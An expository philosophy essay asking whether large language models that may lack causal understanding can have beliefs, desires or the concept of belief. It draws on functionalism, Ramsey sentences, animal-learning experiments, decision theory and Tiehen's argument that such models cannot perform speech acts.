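# Can language models that lack causal understanding have beliefs and desires?

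## Beliefs and desires defined by their causes and effects

Functionalism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays, not the material it consists of. In the best-known version, that role consists of the state's typical causes and effects. For example, seeing rain or being told about it typically causes the belief that it is raining. That belief typically causes further beliefs and, in a person who wants to stay dry, a search for an umbrella. Philosophers developed this account in the 1960s to explain how mental states could be states of the brain. It now bears on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because some researchers hold that these models do not understand causation. Understanding causation means being able to distinguish the effects of changing something from what merely tends to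 accompany it. If beliefs and desires are defined by their causes and effects, a system without that ability might seem incapable of having them.

A system has beliefs and desires if it is in states with the right causes and effects. To grasp what beliefs and desires are, it must have the concepts, so that it can think about beliefs as such. A two-year-old who reaches for a biscuit presumably wants it and believes it is on the plate, even if she has no idea what a belief is. The reverse is harder to imagine, since a creature that understood what beliefs are would presumably have some beliefs about them. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), the philosopher Justin Tiehen argues that language models cannot grasp mental states because they cannot understand causes, but he takes no stand on whether they can form intentions. The stronger conclusion that models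 have no beliefs or desires at all would need its own argument.

A large language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple numerical units joined by connections with adjustable weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how developers make one. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to compute P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given the ones before it. An algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error over a body of text that often contains trillions of words. This produces a "base model", which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked. They also train the most advanced models, often by reinforcement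 learning (training by reward), to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. Developers increasingly put the finished model inside an agent, a larger program that connects it to tools, databases and a memory and lets it act over many steps.

### The occupant of a role

David Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, explained the causal account with a cylindrical combination lock for a bicycle. The lock is unlocked when it is in a state that is typically caused by setting the combination and that typically causes the lock to open when gently pulled. Someone can know this without knowing what is inside the lock. If she takes it apart, she finds a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which allows the lock to open. The alignment of the slots therefore fills the causal role, so for locks of this kind, being unlocked is having the slots aligned.

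Lewis thought that pain and other experiences work the same way. The meaning of the word supplies a causal role, which he called the state's "syndrome of most typical causes and effects", and science finds out what fills it. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, set out the argument in three lines:

- Mental state M = the occupant of causal role R (by the definition of M).
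- Neural state N = the occupant of causal role R (by physiology).
- Therefore M = N.

Lewis's lock example also bears on whether a believer must understand causation, a question he was not asking. The lock has a state with a definite causal role but no understanding of causation. So a causal definition of belief does not by itself imply that a believer must understand causation. That requirement needs a further justification that applies to belief and not to locks.

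In the 1966 paper, Lewis insisted that a definition of this kind must mention causes and effects, "not mere accompaniments", but he required them only to be typical. A perfect actor can show every sign of pain without feeling it, and a totally paralysed person can feel pain without being able to show it. Both cases were problems for behaviourists, who analysed mental states as dispositions to behave, but they are not problems for Lewis, because he treats pain as a real state distinct from its usual signs.

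*The Two Davids and Australian Materialism* (Fisher, 2022) recounts how the Australian philosopher David Armstrong reached much the same account as Lewis, independently and at almost the same time. Armstrong wrote in 1968 that a mental state is primarily a "state of the person apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". He added that some mental states are also apt to result from a certain sort of stimulus. The two differed over where the causal links come from. Armstrong used physiology to support his analysis, while Lewis was content to find the links in the meanings of ordinary mental words.

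Neither version requires the role to be filled by brain tissue. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis (1994) allowed that the definition leaves open whether the role is filled by neural activity, currents on a silicon chip, or the doings of an enormous assemblage of beer cans, though he thought we know enough to rule out the chip and the cans in our own case. A computer is therefore not disqualified by being a computer, but someone would still have to find states in it that have the required causes and effects.

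The way developers train a model also does not settle whether it has beliefs and desires. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that, because a model learned by predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. Causal roles depend on how the trained model's states affect one another and its output. Training on next-token prediction helped shape those states, but it might or might not have produced belief-like ones.

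### Why belief and desire come together

Some behaviour, such as wincing, is more or less characteristic of pain, but it is much harder to say what behaviour is characteristic of a belief. According to Stoljar's summary in *Armstrong's Just-so story about Consciousness*, Armstrong analysed a belief as a state apt to cause a certain sort of behaviour, and a purpose (an intention or desire) as a mental cause that is sensitive to information. In *Materialism, Then and Now*, Godfrey-Smith argues that the analysis of belief fails. Two people who both believe that Baltimore is in Maryland may behave in indefinitely different ways, depending on what they want and what else they believe. Even on a quiz show with a million dollars at stake, they will answer a yes-or-no question about it differently if one of them suspects a trick or thinks the money would corrupt him.

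The philosopher Peter Geach raised this objection in 1957 against Gilbert Ryle, who had written of a gardener's "rain-expecting" behaviour. A gardener who expects rain will act one way if he wants the garden to flourish and another if he is a disgruntled servant who wants it ruined. Samuel Johnson, doing penance in the market-place at Uttoxeter, may have expected the rain and stood bareheaded waiting for it.

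Godfrey-Smith thinks a 1926 essay by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey already contained the remedy. Ramsey considered desires and opinions together and gave each opinion a degree of confidence. As an approximation, people do whatever has the best expected payoff, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. We can then infer small differences in belief from small differences in behaviour. Suppose taking the wrong road would add 1,000 yards to a walker's journey. If she is 90 per cent sure of her road, pressing on adds an expected 100 yards, so she will go up to 100 yards out of her way to ask for directions. If she is 88 per cent sure, she will go up to 120. This calculation assumes that she wants to avoid extra walking. If she is out for the exercise, we can't infer from the same detour how sure she was.

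The effects of most desires also depend on beliefs. A desire to get to work on time could lead to almost any act, given suitable beliefs about trains. Godfrey-Smith allows a few exceptions, such as the desire to shut one's eyes, which aims only at that act.

In *Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay*, Horgan and Woodward (1985) state the principle that connects beliefs and desires. Suppose someone desires that p, and no other desire overrides this one. Suppose she also believes that she can do K and that doing K would bring about p, and does not believe that she has a preferable way to bring it about. Then, other things being equal, the desire and the beliefs cause her to do K.

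This principle involves causation in two ways. First, the desire and the beliefs cause the action, which is a fact about the person, just as the effect of the aligned slots is a fact about the lock. Second, one of the beliefs is about what an action would bring about. This is an instrumental belief, and a bicycle lock has nothing like it. The lock example therefore shows that a thing can fill a causal role without knowing anything about causes, but it leaves open whether the roles of belief and desire require such knowledge.

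### The Ramsey-Lewis method

If the definition of belief mentions desire, and the definition of desire mentions belief, the definitions look circular. Lewis responded by defining all the states at once, as what he later called a "package deal". His method for doing this comes from a different paper by Ramsey.

Lewis introduced this kind of definition with a detective story. A detective tells a group of people that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X met Z in the billiard room and gave him a lead pipe, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names before, but they learn what the names mean from the story, because X is whoever did the things that X does in it. It would have made little difference if the detective had begun with "There exist X, Y and Z such that" and continued as before. That version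 is the *Ramsey sentence* of the original story. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

Tiehen applies the method to a toy theory of the mind with just three clauses:

1. Bodily damage causes pain.
2. Pain causes anxiety.
3. Anxiety causes nail-biting.

The mental words here are "pain" and "anxiety". To form the Ramsey sentence, join the clauses with "and", put a variable in place of each mental word, and state at the front that something answers to each variable:

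∃x∃y (bodily damage causes x & x causes y & y causes nail-biting)

In English: there is something, x, and something, y, such that bodily damage causes x, x causes y, and y causes nail-biting. No mental word is left. The definitions then follow:

- Pain = the x such that, for some y, bodily damage causes x, x causes y, and y causes nail-biting.
- Anxiety = the y such that, for some x, bodily damage causes x, x causes y, and y causes nail-biting.

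The definitions are no longer circular, since neither uses the other word. In any possible world where the sentence is true, "pain" names whatever comes first in the chain there, and "anxiety" names whatever comes second. Where the sentence is false, the words name nothing. In 1972, Lewis held that they also name nothing if several pairs of states fit, but by 1994 he preferred to call them ambiguous in that case.

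The toy theory's three clauses are far too few. A machine could be built in which damage raises the pressure in a chamber, the pressure opens a valve, and the open valve makes a jaw bite nails. The toy theory would count the pressure as pain and the open valve as anxiety, which nobody should accept. For the real definition, Lewis proposed collecting all the common-knowledge platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and bodily responses affect one another. A state would have to fit most of them but not all, so a few false platitudes would do no harm. The definition treats belief as a single relation between a person and any proposition she might believe, much as temperature relates an object to a number.

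This method defines mental terms together, so whether one applies depends on whether the others do. Lewis accepted that if nothing came near to fitting common-sense psychology, there would be no pains, beliefs or desires at all. A language model therefore needs more than one internal state that looks rather like a belief. It also needs something in the role of desire and something in the role of action, all related in roughly the right way. How close the fit must be is vague, and this probably explains some of the disagreement about language models.

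The method removes "pain" and "anxiety" from the toy theory but deliberately keeps "causes", which it leaves undefined. Lewis said that the defining words must be sufficient for speaking of stimuli, responses and the causal relations among them. As Tiehen points out, a learner who had never heard of pain or anxiety could pick up both concepts from the Ramsey sentence, and one might even teach them to an AI system that way. But the learner would already need to understand causation, because the sentence defines pain and anxiety by their causes and effects.

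Reading "causes" as "tends to go along with" would not help such a learner. Suppose an injury produces both a pain and a bruise, and the pain causes anxiety but the bruise, hidden under a sleeve, does not. The bruise still tends to go along with both the injury and the anxiety, so on this weaker reading it fits the definition of "pain" as well as the pain does.

For the person biting her nails to be in pain, on the toy theory, the Ramsey sentence has to be true and she has to be in the state that comes first in the chain. She does not have to understand the sentence or have any notion of what a cause is.

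## Whether having a belief or a desire requires representing causes

A person can be in pain without any notion of a cause, but belief may be more demanding, because people act on instrumental beliefs, such as the belief that an umbrella will keep the rain off. A philosopher might require any of three things of a believer:

1. Its states have the right causes and effects.
2. Some of its beliefs are about what its actions would bring about.
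3. It has the concept of belief.

A system can have states with the right causes and effects without understanding causes, since even a bicycle lock has such a state. But without causal understanding, it may be unable to have beliefs about what actions would bring about, because these seem to be beliefs about causes. It would also lack the concept of belief if the theory-theory is correct, since on that view people understand minds through a tacit causal theory of how mental states produce behaviour. Whether the system can have beliefs therefore depends on which of these things belief requires.

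### Dispositions to act

In 1984 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire together, as dispositions to act. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote his two definitions, which come to this:

- Someone desires that P if she tends to act in ways that would help to make P true, supposing that her beliefs were true.
- Someone believes that P if she tends to act in ways that would help to satisfy her desires, supposing that P and her other beliefs were true.

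Suppose a man sets off for the station at noon because he wants to go to Leeds and believes a train leaves at ten past twelve. If his belief is true, the walk would get him what he wants. If the railway has cancelled the train, the walk is futile, but he still has the belief and the desire, because the definitions concern what his walk would achieve if his beliefs were true.

Stalnaker uses a causal phrase, "help to make P true", to describe the man's behaviour, but the man himself need not think in causal terms. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accordingly hold that on a view like this even a simple reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards, could have beliefs. The program would only have to respond to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goal. A program that takes a new route through a maze when a wall moves might qualify, even if it doesn't represent anything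 as the cause of anything else.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a language model might represent the world and still lack desires or the right dispositions to act. On Stalnaker's definitions, such a model would have no beliefs, however well it understood causes.

The more common worry is that definitions of this kind are too generous. *Intentionality* (Allen, 2001) recounts an old dispute about thermostats, in which the tension of a metal coil varies with the room's temperature and switches the heating on and off. The computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to credit thermostats with beliefs on such grounds, and the philosopher John Searle vehemently disagreed. Allen suggests, among other things, looking for a system that can treat its own representations as mistaken. A thermostat can't do this. If someone bends the coil by hand, the heating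 responds just as it would to a change in the room's temperature.

Desire raises a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) begins with the simple theory that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. A woman with a stutter is disposed to act in ways that produce stuttering, so the theory absurdly implies that she wants to stutter. Many philosophers therefore prefer a version on which to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one *believes* is likely to bring it about. The woman does not look for ways to stutter, so this version does not imply that she wants to.

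On the repaired theory, unlike the simple one, the agent has to think about what causes what, not just the theorist. An agent with no beliefs about what its actions cause would therefore have no desires.

The stutter is hardly a good enough reason to accept that result, and there are other repairs.

In one version, which the philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed, a desire is a state whose function is to produce certain actions. Presumably none of the woman's states has the function of making her stutter, so she does not count as wanting to stutter, and this explanation does not require her to have beliefs about causes. This version also copes better with an example from Dennis Stampe. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the belief makes him serve that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will produce a double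 fault, yet he does not want one. Other theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tie desire to pleasure, to the appearance of goodness, to attention or to learning from reward, and their basic definitions do not mention beliefs about the effects of actions.

### A rat and a lever

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set a stricter standard for animals in 1990. They defended it against the philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff in a short reply, *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995). In their view, we should explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action results from the rational interaction of a desire and an instrumental belief. The desire is for some outcome, O. The belief has the form cause(R, access(O)), meaning that making the response R causes access to O.

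Suppose a hungry rat has learned to press a lever for food pellets. It may press because it wants pellets and believes that pressing produces them. But the pressing might also be a habit, which the sight of the lever triggers without any thought of food. Or the lever may have become a sign of food that attracts the rat, much as a bell made Pavlov's dogs salivate. All three explanations predict that the rat will press the lever, so the experimenter has to change something to tell them apart.

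In an outcome-devaluation test, she lets the rat eat pellets until it no longer wants them, then returns it to the lever. She delivers no pellets during the test, so the rat can't learn anything new about what pressing now earns. In an omission test, she reverses the arrangement: pellets arrive if the rat leaves the lever alone, and pressing cancels them. The explanations predict different results:

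| What drives the pressing | The rat no longer wants pellets | Pressing now cancels the pellets |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Keeps pressing | Keeps pressing, at least for a while |
| Attraction to a sign of food | Presses less | Keeps returning to the lever |
| Desire for food and belief that pressing brings it | Presses less | Stops pressing |

The contrast between habit and goal-directed action follows *The three principles of action*, which treats both tests as ways to distinguish them. The row about attraction shows why the devaluation test is not enough by itself. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, researchers reactivated rats' memory of lever-pressing and gave some rats the drug MK-801 and others salt water. The rats given salt water responded both to changes in the value of the food and to changes in what pressing achieved. The drugged rats still responded to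 the value of the food but seemed less sensitive to changes in what pressing achieved. Mere attraction to signs of food may have driven their remaining behaviour. This is why Dickinson and Pérez (2018), in *Actions and Habits*, require that the effect of devaluation also depend on the relation between the action and the outcome.

Allen and Bekoff objected that an animal might fail an omission test and still have the instrumental belief. Some chicks in an earlier experiment kept approaching a food bowl even though approaching usually kept them from getting the food. They still got it about 30 per cent of the time, which might have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching leads to food.

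Heyes and Dickinson replied with the record of a single pigeon. A small visual signal had reliably preceded food, so the pigeon pecked at it. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked. Since the signal no longer preceded food, the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. The signal then preceded food again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It completed this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking brings food, getting food without pecking should not have revived the pecking, so the behavior looks much more like attraction to a signal.

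Heyes and Dickinson did not think any one test was decisive, because the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. For example, Dickinson and a colleague found that switching rats from hunger to thirst changed what they did only if they had previously had both the sugar water and the food pellets used in the experiments while thirsty. Apparently the rats had to learn what the sugar water was worth when they were thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this would have expected thirst to make the rats work harder for sugar water and, when it didn't, would have wrongly concluded that they were not acting on a desire.

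The criteria therefore concern when we are entitled to explain an action by belief and desire. An animal that fails them might still have beliefs that don't control the behaviour in question. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* reports a similar separation in people. Allen and Bekoff made a similar suggestion about animals. Heyes and Dickinson replied that if a state never controls behaviour that is rational given its content, it is hard to see how anyone could find out that it has that content.

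They also explained why the tests have to be strange. Evolution has fitted living things to their usual surroundings, so even mindless behaviour, such as a sunflower turning towards the sun, looks rational there. Only an unusual arrangement, such as food that arrives when the animal holds back, can distinguish an animal that acts on a belief from one with a useful reflex. The same caution seems right for a language model, because its sensible replies to familiar kinds of question may reflect its fit to its training text.

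Some philosophers think that purposive action requires less than Heyes and Dickinson claim. Butterfill, in *Two kinds of purposive action*, describes someone who runs when he sees that the last bus is about to leave. He may be running to reach the bus before it goes, or so that the driver will see him and wait, and he may not have considered which. Butterfill thinks that some actions occur because they are in fact reasonable, and others because the agent takes them to be reasonable. He thinks rats, dogs and infants perform only the first kind. On one theory he discusses, a fact is a reason for an action of this kind because the mechanism that produces the action normally succeeds only when that fact holds. A mechanism could depend in this way on the fact that levers deliver food, even if it contained no belief that they do.

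Instrumental beliefs also don't require a general understanding of causation. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where their reasons for action are tied to a particular context. A rat might know what a particular lever does but be unable to apply the idea of a cause to anything else. If so, a system could fail many tests of causal reasoning and still have some instrumental beliefs.

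### An agent that relies on conditional probabilities

Suppose, though, that a system has no causal beliefs at all, and knows only how likely each outcome is given each act. It could still make choices by the rule of evidential decision theory:

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

Here V(A) is the value of an act, P(O | A) is the probability of an outcome given that act, and U(O) is how much the agent values the outcome. The agent picks the act with the highest value. The formula does not distinguish an act that produces an outcome from an act that is merely a sign of it.

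Such an agent would pass the rat's tests. Suppose a pellet is worth 10 to it and the effort of pressing is worth −1. If a pellet arrives half the time when it presses and a tenth of the time when it doesn't, pressing is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 and waiting is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, so it presses. Once it is full and pellets are worth nothing, pressing is worth −1 and waiting 0, so it stops. In the omission test, it learns that pellets never arrive when it presses and arrive half the time when it waits. Pressing is then worth −1 and waiting 5, so it stops pressing.

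The standard measure of how much an outcome depends on an action is a difference between conditional probabilities, ΔP = P(O | A) − P(O | not A). In Dickinson and Pérez's simulation, instrumental beliefs are also based on the correlation the animal has experienced between how often it acts and how often the outcome occurs. A belief based on a correlation can still be about a cause, but these tests do not show that it is.

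An agent can rely on conditional probabilities it learned by trying things out, provided nothing else influenced both what it tried and what happened. Conditional probabilities learned from records of what others did can mislead it. For example, in a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 have asthma. Ninety of those 100 carry inhalers, and 18 of the 90 have a bad attack during the year. Five of the ten who don't carry one also have an attack. Nobody without asthma carries an inhaler or has an attack. The probability of an attack is therefore 20 per cent among people with inhalers (18 of 90) and about 0.5 per cent among people without them (5 of 910). An evidential agent that wants to avoid attacks, and doesn't know whether it has asthma, will leave the inhaler at home. This is a mistake, because an inhaler never makes an attack more likely and may prevent one.

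Read strictly, Stalnaker's definitions make it awkward to say that this agent wants to avoid attacks and believes the statistics. Its beliefs about the figures are all true, yet leaving the inhaler behind does not help it avoid attacks. It is still more natural to say that the agent has true beliefs about how often things go together, and acts on them as if they were beliefs about causes, than to say that it falsely believes that inhalers cause attacks. If it learns that it has asthma, it will compare 20 per cent with 50 per cent and pick up the inhaler at once, although it has learned nothing new about what inhalers do.

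So the agent's states seem to play the roles of belief and desire well enough in most situations, but go wrong when something is a sign of an outcome without being a means to it. Lewis required only that a state fit most of the platitudes of common-sense psychology. Richard Jeffrey, who gave evidential decision theory its classic form, offered his theory as an account of what degrees of belief and desire are. An agent like this would lack instrumental beliefs in Heyes and Dickinson's sense, but it would be odd to say it believes nothing about asthma.

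An agent faces a further difficulty with an action it has never tried, because it has no record of what followed. In one experiment, rats learned that a light came before a tone and that the light also came before food. When they later heard the tone, they looked for food, as though the light must have come on. Other rats had the same training and then received a new lever that sounded the tone as soon as they pressed it. These rats looked for food much less often, which makes sense if they took themselves, and not the light, to have caused the tone. An agent that used only the probability of food given the tone would have looked just as often in both cases.

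Blaisdell and Waldmann (2011) approach such behaviour with a model of how animals might distinguish causal from non-causal correlations, which assumes that rats and people have evolved to approximate rational causal inference. Sceptics think simpler associative processes could explain the rats' behaviour. If the causal interpretation is right, rats have some causal understanding that the evidential agent lacks, and tests that vary only the value of the food or the payoff from a familiar lever would not have revealed it.

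### Davidson's argument that believers need the concept of belief

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that animals have no beliefs or desires. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* explains, he held that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, and that having the concept requires language, which animals lack. He also thought that all other thoughts, including desires, depend on beliefs.

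Davidson used surprise to argue that having a belief requires having the concept of belief. Suppose someone believes there is a coin in her pocket, reaches in and finds nothing. If she really had the belief, she should be surprised. Davidson thought that to be surprised is to realise that what she believed was false, which requires the concept of belief.

This argument could be turned against a system that speaks fluently but does not understand causes:

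1. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
2. Anything that has the concept of belief understands causation.
3. This system does not understand causation.
4. Therefore, this system has no beliefs.

The first premise comes from Davidson and the second from the theory-theory. If both are true, Tiehen's conclusion that language models do not grasp what beliefs are would imply that they have no beliefs. Having language would not help a model, because this version of the argument does not rely on Davidson's claim about language.

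The first premise is open to doubt. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, points out that two- and three-year-olds tell people what they want and think, as when a child says she thinks the ball is under the bed. But on the traditional account, children do not understand until about four that someone can have a false belief. If having the concept of belief means understanding this, three-year-olds have beliefs without having the concept.

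Some psychologists now think, based on nonverbal tests, that much younger infants understand false beliefs. Roskies replies that in that case the concept of belief does not require language, so Davidson's argument about animals fails anyway. That reply does not answer the argument about causation, which has no premise about language. If infants have the concept of belief from the start, they are not counterexamples to the first premise.

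Peter Carruthers argues that surprise requires only a mechanism that detects a conflict between two contents. One part of the mind registers that there is a coin in the pocket and another registers that there isn't. The conflict widens the eyes, heightens alertness and directs attention to the pocket. The person may notice these changes, but she does not have to think about her earlier belief *as a belief*. This objection does not depend on when children acquire the concept of belief. Searle and Michael Tye likewise hold that a creature can revise its beliefs in the light of evidence without being aware that it is doing so. If they are right, surprise does not support the claim that believers need the concept of belief. Glock takes some of Davidson's other arguments about animals more seriously, but in *Animals, thoughts and concepts* he also finds the argument from surprise "uncompelling".

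In places, Davidson seems to make the less demanding claim that a believer must appreciate that the world can differ from how she takes it to be. Even infants may appreciate this. In an experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds watched someone put a toy behind a screen and then add another. They looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal one toy than when it revealed two. Allen reports an anecdote about vervet monkeys in which low-ranking males treated an infant less aggressively when they could see its mother watching through glass than when she was behind a one-way mirror. After they had been aggressive in front of the mirror, she was aggressive towards them. After a few such experiences, males in a cage with a one-way mirror paid more attention to the mirror than to the infant. They may have learned that they could be watched even when they seemed not to be.

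Roskies concludes that Davidson's argument works only if "the concept of belief" changes its meaning partway through, and the argument about causation may have the same problem. If having the concept means fully understanding how beliefs arise and lead to action, the second premise is plausible, but it is doubtful that every believer has that understanding. If it means only sensing that things may not be as they seem, more believers may have the concept, but it isn't obvious that they need to understand causation to have it.

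## The argument that without a grasp of causation there is no grasp of belief or desire

A creature may have beliefs without having the concept of belief. Tiehen argues that anything with the concept must understand causation, and that language models don't. His argument runs as follows:

1. Language models cannot understand causal relations.
2. To have a theory of mind is to hold a causal theory of how mental states arise and produce behaviour.
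3. Nothing has the concepts of belief, desire and intention unless it has a theory of mind.
4. Therefore, language models do not have the concepts of belief, desire and intention.

The conclusion follows if holding a causal theory requires understanding causation, and that premise is hard to deny. For example, a parrot that says "fear causes flight" does not hold a theory about fear.

Tiehen's premise that language models lack causal understanding comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who thinks that no system can learn about causes from statistical data alone. Tiehen admits that Pearl's view is controversial, and mostly asks what follows if it is right.

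The premise about theory of mind is the theory-theory, which Tiehen regards as the leading account in cognitive science. On this account, theory of mind is a tacit theory, which would include claims such as that beliefs and desires combine to cause action. Some psychologists define theory of mind in causal terms. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, take it to involve a causal model of mental states and behaviour. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes this "causal" theory of mind from an "associative" one, which only predicts behaviour from cues. For example, suppose Sally leaves a marble in a basket and someone moves it while she is out. A child who knows only that people look for things where they last saw them will correctly predict that Sally will look in the basket, without thinking about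 what she believes.

Tiehen has to show that the concept of belief requires a causal theory, whatever "theory of mind" means. If a theory of mind is causal by definition, premise 2 is hard to dispute, but premise 3 is a strong claim, because someone might have the concept of belief without a causal theory. If "theory of mind" means whatever ability people use to attribute mental states, premise 3 is nearly a truism, but premise 2 is a strong claim.

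### The undefined word in the definition

The Ramsey sentence is his illustration of why it does. The sentence for the toy theory of pain and anxiety leaves "causes" undefined. Suppose we try to help a learner who doesn't know that word by replacing it with a variable too:

∃R∃x∃y (bodily damage R x & x R y & y R nail-biting)

In English, the sentence means that there are a relation R and two things x and y such that bodily damage bears R to x, x bears R to y, and y bears R to nail-biting. This is true only because it is so easy to make true, and the learner can no longer learn anything about pain from it. For example, x could be dandruff, y could be thunder, and R could be the relation that holds only between damage and dandruff, dandruff and thunder, and thunder and nail-biting.

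In *Troubles with the Canberra Plan*, Raatikainen traces this kind of objection to Newman, who raised it against Bertrand Russell in a 1928 paper. If we replace every non-logical word in a theory with a variable, the result is true of almost any world that contains enough things. So some words must keep their meanings, and in a causal definition of the mind, "causes" is one of them.

But the Ramsey sentence may not be the only way to learn what pain is. People often have a concept of something without knowing what defines it. In an earlier paper, *The Role Functionalist Theory of Absences*, Tiehen assumes that every genuine property has a set of causal powers that are necessary and sufficient for having it. If that is true of being round, a child can still recognise round things without knowing which powers those are. So for the argument to work, belief must have a causal role that makes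 it what it is, and that role must also be part of what people know when they understand the word "belief". Lewis thought it was, and so do theory-theorists who make the causal theory a condition of having the concept.

The argument doesn't depend on anything special about minds, such as consciousness, so Tiehen extends it to intuitive physics, the everyday ability to predict and explain how objects behave from features such as their size, shape and velocity. Some cognitive scientists think this ability also rests on a causal theory. If they are right, and language models don't understand causes, the models don't grasp intuitive physics either. Tiehen welcomes this result. He points out that Brenden Lake and colleagues, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, and Melanie Mitchell had all grouped intuitive physics with the grasp of beliefs and desires when criticising deep learning, the method behind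 language models.

The parallel, however, makes the argument easier to refute. If a model understood why a tall stack of blocks falls over, the premise that it cannot understand any causal relations would be false. The argument about minds would then fail too, even if nobody had tested the model on minds.

Tiehen's conclusion is also narrower than it may sound, because he denies only that models have intentions or beliefs *about* mental states. He contrasts his view with that of Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who argue that models cannot perform speech acts because they cannot form intentions. His argument leaves open whether a model can believe that it is raining in Murcia, but it implies that a model cannot believe that a priest there believes it is raining.

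### Assertion and the praying chatbot

This limited conclusion would still matter a lot if talking to people requires thoughts about their minds. The philosopher Paul Grice held that to mean something is to intend to affect an audience in a particular way. *Large Language Models theory of mind and pragmatics* (Lenci, 2024) gives a version of his definition on which a speaker means that p if she intends her hearer to think that p, to recognise this intention, and to have that recognition as his main reason for thinking that p.

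Suppose a man leaves a dripping umbrella in the hall so that his wife will think it is raining. He hasn't told her anything. He wants her to rely on the umbrella, not on his intention. If he instead says "It's raining", he expects her to see that he wants her to believe it, and to believe it for that reason.

Tiehen builds on Peter Strawson's development of this idea. On the analysis he considers, someone asserts that it is raining by doing the following:

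- uttering a sentence that conventionally means that it is raining,
- with the intention
- of causing
- a belief in the hearer
- by means of the hearer's recognition of that intention.

He grants that models can utter the sentence. He would also accept an "objective" in place of an intention, as Mitchell Green and Jan Michel propose, since some kinds of intention arguably require consciousness. His case rests mainly on the last two conditions. To meet them, a speaker must think about the hearer's belief and about the hearer's recognition of the speaker's intention. If models have no concepts of these states, they cannot meet the conditions and so cannot assert anything.

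Many theorists think that requests, promises and other speech acts also depend on the kind of intentions Grice described. If so, models cannot perform these acts either. The sentences models produce would still have their dictionary meanings, but nobody would mean anything *by* them. Tiehen offers this as one way to understand the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots".

His example is a church in Murcia, Spain, that uses a chatbot to handle prayer requests on social media. Historically, rain was more likely after the church had prayed for it, apparently because droughts prompted the prayers and also tended to be followed by rain. The chatbot learns to write "Please God, make it rain" when users mention a drought, just as a human employee might. Tiehen denies that it is praying and calls it a mere "prayer parrot", because it does not understand that its words might have any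 causal connection with later rain, and has no idea that God, or anyone else, might recognise what it wants and act on it.

A farmer who has lost his faith might also pray without expecting it to work, but he understands what it would mean for God to hear him and send rain. Tiehen thinks the chatbot lacks even that understanding. Since Tiehen stipulates that the chatbot's behaviour may match the employee's, the example illustrates his conclusion but gives little independent reason to accept it. Someone who thinks the chatbot does represent an audience will describe the case differently.

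Others have reached similar conclusions about speech acts through different arguments. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) cites Reto Gubelmann, and Zachary Rosen and Rick Dale, among the sceptics, and Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne for the narrower view that models may be capable only of assertions. Tiehen points out a way to resist his own conclusion. On expressionist theories, an assertion expresses the speaker's belief, and the speaker need not intend to produce a belief in anyone else. If she can express a belief without thinking about it as a belief, a model might make assertions without having the concept of belief. Tiehen does not argue against such theories, but assumes that the correct theory of speech acts requires speakers to have thoughts about mental states.

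Young children make that assumption look doubtful. Tiehen says that six-year-olds obviously make assertions, but so do three-year-olds, whose understanding of false belief is disputed. He could reply that three-year-olds have a simpler theory of mind that is already causal, and he cites work by Alison Gopnik and colleagues showing that young children are good at inferring hidden causes. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that a speaker can make assertions with much less than an adult's concept of belief.

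### Intending an effect

The condition that the speaker must intend to *cause* a belief makes it hard for Tiehen to stay neutral about intentions. He says that models can't form such an intention because they have no grasp of causation. But intending to open a door or fix a program also involves intending to cause something. If models can't intend to cause anything, they can have hardly any ordinary intentions, whether or not these are about minds.

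The best reply is that an intention can aim at an effect without being about causation. A toddler who swings at a tower of bricks intends it to fall, but she need not think of herself as causing it to fall. On a dispositional account such as Stalnaker's, it may be enough for her to have this intention that she tends to do what would bring the tower down if her beliefs were true.

This preserves the neutrality, but a speaker could then likewise intend that her hearer believe it is raining without thinking about causing the belief, so the word "causing" in the analysis would no longer exclude anyone. Some philosophers already prefer to say that a speaker aims to give her hearer a *reason* to believe something. Tiehen is willing to accept a non-causal version of the condition, since his main case concerns the hearer's belief and the hearer's recognition of the intention.

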